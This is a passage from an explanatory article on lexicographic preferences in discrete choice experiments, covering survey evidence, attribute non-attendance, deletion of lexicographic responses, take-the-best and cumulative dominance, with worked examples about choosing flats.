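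Richer people were also more likely to choose the fastest trip every time, and poorer people using public transport were more likely to always choose the cheapest. Dina's kind of shortcut would not obviously produce this pattern. If people were simplifying because they were tired, lexicographic answers should have become more common towards the end of the surveys, but they did not. Some people may still have simplified the first questions while they were learning the task.

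Few respondents seem to have resembled Carla. Only 36 per cent of the car commuters who answered lexicographically said that a single attribute had been decisive, compared with 12 per cent of those who made trade-offs. People may misremember how they chose, but most evidently thought that other attributes mattered.

This evidence rules out Carla and Dina better than it separates Ana from Beth. A lexicographic traveller would also call her top attribute very important, and people's incomes could affect which attribute they put first. Killi and colleagues acknowledge that giving different groups different ranges would have tested this more directly. They cite four other studies suggesting that some people who answer lexicographically will accept a trade if the compensation is higher, as Beth would.

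They also describe a study of route choice that allowed for thresholds. Safety was the main attribute for which people required a minimum before considering anything else, and they traded time against tolls. This resembles Encarnación's satisfactory levels more than a priority order that applies at every level.

### People who ignore attributes

Researchers have recently paid more attention to people who ignore some of the attributes in a survey. Economists call this *attribute non-attendance*. Researchers can ask people which attributes they ignored, or infer it by estimating how many people's answers fit a weight of zero on an attribute.

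In *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026) cite a review of 32 articles in which, on average, 30 per cent of respondents ignored the cost. The share ranged from zero to 78 per cent across studies. Someone who ignores the cost will seem willing to pay any price for a better option, although she might not be if she had to spend real money.

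Most researchers do not check for non-attendance, which means ignoring some attributes when choosing. Hindsley and colleagues found 70 choice experiments published between 2021 and 2025 in six leading journals of environmental and resource economics. Three-quarters never mentioned non-attendance, and only two made it a main part of their analysis.

They then reanalysed two surveys by dividing respondents into a group that considered every attribute and a group that ignored them all. In a survey of 906 people about restoring Sarasota Bay in Florida, the second group made up an estimated 24 per cent. Allowing for this group reduced the estimates of what people would pay for each improvement by 15 to 20 per cent. In a survey of 485 anglers choosing charter-boat trips, the second group made up 45 per cent, and allowing for it raised most of the estimates of what anglers would pay to be allowed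 to keep more fish.

These percentages do not measure lexicographic answering. Someone who ignores every attribute is in effect choosing at random, and someone who ignores only the cost can still make trade-offs among the other attributes. Answers look lexicographic only when a person ignores all attributes but one, as Dina did.

### Deleting lexicographic answers

Researchers sometimes delete lexicographic answers before estimating what people would pay, because the standard models assume that people trade off attributes, so such answers look like errors. Goswami and colleagues cite *Using discrete choice experiments to derive welfare estimates* (McIntosh and Ryan, 2002) in connection with this practice in health care.

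Deletion can bias the results badly if the people removed are like Beth. Suppose three tenants value a commute one minute shorter at 6, 18 and 60 a month, an average of 28. In questions 1 to 3, the first tenant always takes the cheaper flat and the third always takes the closer one. Only the second switches, so deleting the other two leaves an estimate of 18.

The Danish survey shows how large the effect can be. Hess and colleagues estimated the average value of an hour's travel time, in Danish kroner, with and without each group.

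| People included | Value of an hour | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37.92 | |
| Without those who always chose the cheaper route | 56.12 | +48% |
| Without those who always chose the faster route | 28.32 | −25% |
| Without either group | 44.20 | +17% |

Hess and colleagues note that the model fits the remaining answers better after these deletions, and for this survey they lean towards removing the problematic respondents. But the better fit is weak evidence that the deleted answers were mistaken, because removing the people with the most extreme values of time leaves a more uniform group, which a model with a single value of time will fit better.

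Keeping all the answers can also cause bias. Killi and colleagues explain that if people like Dina are simplifying, the estimated value of the attribute they look at will be too high. If people like Beth are responding to ranges that are too narrow, the estimates may be too low. How to treat the answers therefore depends on why people gave them, which researchers cannot tell from the answers alone. Hess and colleagues would ideally exclude only answers that researchers can show to be inconsistent with their model, but they call current methods for identifying these rudimentary.

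Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, recommend caution in deleting answers that seem irrational, because doing so may remove valid preferences, make the sample less representative and leave less data. They also cite evidence that standard models with a random component may be able to handle such answers.

Similar concerns apply to deleting respondents who choose a dominated option. Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) explains that deleting them may be reasonable if they misunderstood the question or weren't paying attention. But some may feel so strongly about a type of treatment that they choose it even when the listed attributes favour the alternative, and deleting them would remove the strongest preferences in the sample.

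The article gives lexicographic preference as one possible cause of dominated choices. A lexicographic preference over the listed attributes cannot be the cause, because it always ranks the dominating option higher. But a patient whose first priority is to avoid surgery might choose a dominated option if the survey does not list surgery as an attribute. Someone like Carla, who cares about only one attribute, might also choose a dominated option when the two options tie on that attribute.

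### Fitting lexicographic rules to shoppers

Marketing researchers have fitted lexicographic rules to each person's choices. As Kohli and colleagues explain, the goal is to find the order of attribute levels that agrees with as many of the person's pairwise choices as possible. Trying every order is impractical for larger problems, so researchers build one up a step at a time, which is faster but may miss the best order.

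Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, developed an exact method for a moderate number of product features. They applied it to 339 people's preferences among smartphones and 201 people's preferences among computers. Their most general rule, *lexicographic by aspects*, orders individual features instead of whole attributes. A buyer might first favour phones at the lowest price, then phones of a certain brand, and then phones at the middle price over those at the highest. Under the ordinary rule, she would finish comparing prices before considering brand.

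Allowing variants of the standard lexicographic rule greatly increases the number of people who seem to be lexicographic. In Kohli and Jedidi's *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, two-thirds of the people choosing among personal computers used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used the standard one. Some increase is to be expected, because a larger family of rules can fit more people.

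In a choice experiment on tablet computers, Kohli and colleagues estimated a lexicographic rule for each person. These rules fitted and predicted choices substantially better than a multinomial logit model, a standard model in which people choose the option with the highest weighted sum of attributes plus a random error.

This does not show that the shoppers refused trade-offs. For any lexicographic rule over a finite set of features, some weighted sum gives the same ranking, so weighted sums with separate weights for each shopper could have made the same predictions. The lexicographic rules may have done better because they are simpler and so easier to estimate from a few choices.

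### Take-the-best

Someone who weighs every attribute may still want to know how often a lexicographic shortcut would change her choice. Psychologists have studied a similar question about prediction. In 1996 Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described *take-the-best*, a rule for guessing which of two things has more of some unknown quantity, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The rule uses *cues*, known facts that help with the guess, such as whether a city has a university.

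The rule ranks cues by their *validity*, which is the share of correct guesses a cue gives when it distinguishes between the two things. Suppose there are 50 pairs in which only one city has a university, and that city is larger in 40 of them. The validity of the cue is 40/50 = 0.8. To compare two cities, one then follows these steps:

1. Look at the cue with the highest validity.
2. If it favours one city, guess that city and stop.
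3. If it does not, go on to the next cue, and guess at random if no cues are left.

Take-the-best is therefore a lexicographic rule that considers cues in order of their past success. Goswami and colleagues quote Goldstein and Gigerenzer's view that people often look up only one or two cues and avoid searching for conflicting evidence.

Ignoring the remaining cues often makes no difference to the choice. For yes/no cues, Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage identified a condition under which take-the-best always gives the same choice as a weighted sum. Each cue's weight must be greater than the sum of all the later weights, as with the place-value weights of 4, 2 and 1.

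### Cumulative dominance

The two rules can agree on most pairs even when the weights are much more equal than this. Manel Baucells, Juan Carrasco and Robin Hogarth (2008) explained why with a condition called *cumulative dominance*. The yes/no attributes are listed from the largest weight to the smallest, and each alternative gets a 1 for every attribute it has and a 0 for every one it lacks. Alternative x cumulatively dominates y if, at every point in the list, x has at least as many 1s so far as y, and at some point it has more.

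Suppose a tenant cares most about a balcony, then a garage, then a garden. Flat x has a balcony and a garden, and flat y has a garage and a garden. The running totals are 1, 1, 2 for x and 0, 1, 2 for y, so x cumulatively dominates y. But x does not dominate y in the ordinary sense, because y has a garage and x does not.

If x cumulatively dominates y, every weighted sum with positive weights that get smaller down the list ranks x higher. To see this, let Dₖ be x's lead over y after the first k attributes. The difference between the weighted sums of x and y is

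(w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Dₙ₋₁ + wₙDₙ.

The weights decrease and x is never behind, so no term is negative. At least one term is positive, because x is ahead at some point. The lexicographic rule also prefers x, because x must have the 1 on the first attribute where the two differ. So the tenant gets the same answer from both rules and doesn't need to know the exact weights.

If every combination of yes/no attributes is available, we can count the pairs in which one alternative dominates the other and the pairs in which one cumulatively dominates the other.

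| Attributes | Pairs | Dominance | Cumulative dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 (83%) | 6 (100%) |
| 3 | 28 | 19 (68%) | 27 (96%) |
| 4 | 120 | 65 (54%) | 110 (92%) |
| 5 | 496 | 211 (43%) | 430 (87%) |

The last column includes every pair in the column before it. With three attributes, the rules can disagree only when comparing a flat that has just a balcony with one that has just a garage and a garden. They agree on that pair too if the balcony's weight is greater than the weights of the garage and garden combined.

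Real alternatives do not cover every combination of attribute values evenly, so Özgür Şimşek (2013) examined 51 natural data sets. Dominance, cumulative dominance and weights of the kind Martignon and Hoffrage described were all common. As a result, simple rules could often match the accuracy of a weighted sum while using less information.

### When the rules disagree about flats

Attributes with more than two levels leave more room for the two rules to disagree, because an option can be slightly better on one attribute and much worse on another. We can check this with the 30 possible flats from the first example, which combine two or three bedrooms with three commutes and five rents. The lexicographic rule compares bedrooms first, then commute, then rent. The weighted sum gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, as before.

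The 30 flats form 435 pairs. The lexicographic rule and the weighted sum agree on 401 of them, or 92 per cent. In 14 pairs the weighted sum scores the flats equally while the lexicographic rule prefers one, and in the other 20 the rules prefer different flats. If the tenant's values follow the weighted sum, then in those 20 pairs the lexicographic rule picks a flat worth 9.5 points less to her on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest loss is 20 points, when she takes flat B, with three bedrooms, a 40-minute commute and a rent of 1200, over a flat with two bedrooms, a 20-minute commute and a rent of 800.

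The rules agree less often on the five flats actually on the market. They rank seven of the ten pairs the same way and two in opposite ways, and the weighted sum gives both flats in the last pair the same score. Markets tend to have this effect because landlords charge more for better flats. A flat that is cheaper and better in every other way is soon taken, so more of the remaining comparisons involve a trade-off.

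Agreement also depends on having the right priority order. If the tenant puts rent first by mistake, the lexicographic rule picks E from the five flats, while the weighted sum picks D.

### Good predictions and lexicographic values

Agreement between the two rules in prediction tasks does not show that a person's values are lexicographic. Someone guessing which city is larger can stop at the first useful cue because the others would rarely change her answer, and she can check the guess against a census. Stopping there saves effort and doesn't express a view about what matters. A person with lexicographic values would decide by the first difference even if she had already looked at everything else and could take it into account without effort.

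The same caution applies when researchers predict people's choices. The tenant for whom a balcony is worth 4 points, a garage 3 and a garden 2 accepts trade-offs, because she adds up the points for every flat. Yet a lexicographic rule that puts the balcony first, then the garage, then the garden predicts her choice correctly in 27 of the 28 possible pairs. It fails only when one flat has just a balcony and the other has just a garage and a garden, because she prefers the second flat, with 5 points to 4. A researcher who tested her on randomly chosen pairs could easily miss this exception and conclude that the balcony had absolute priority.
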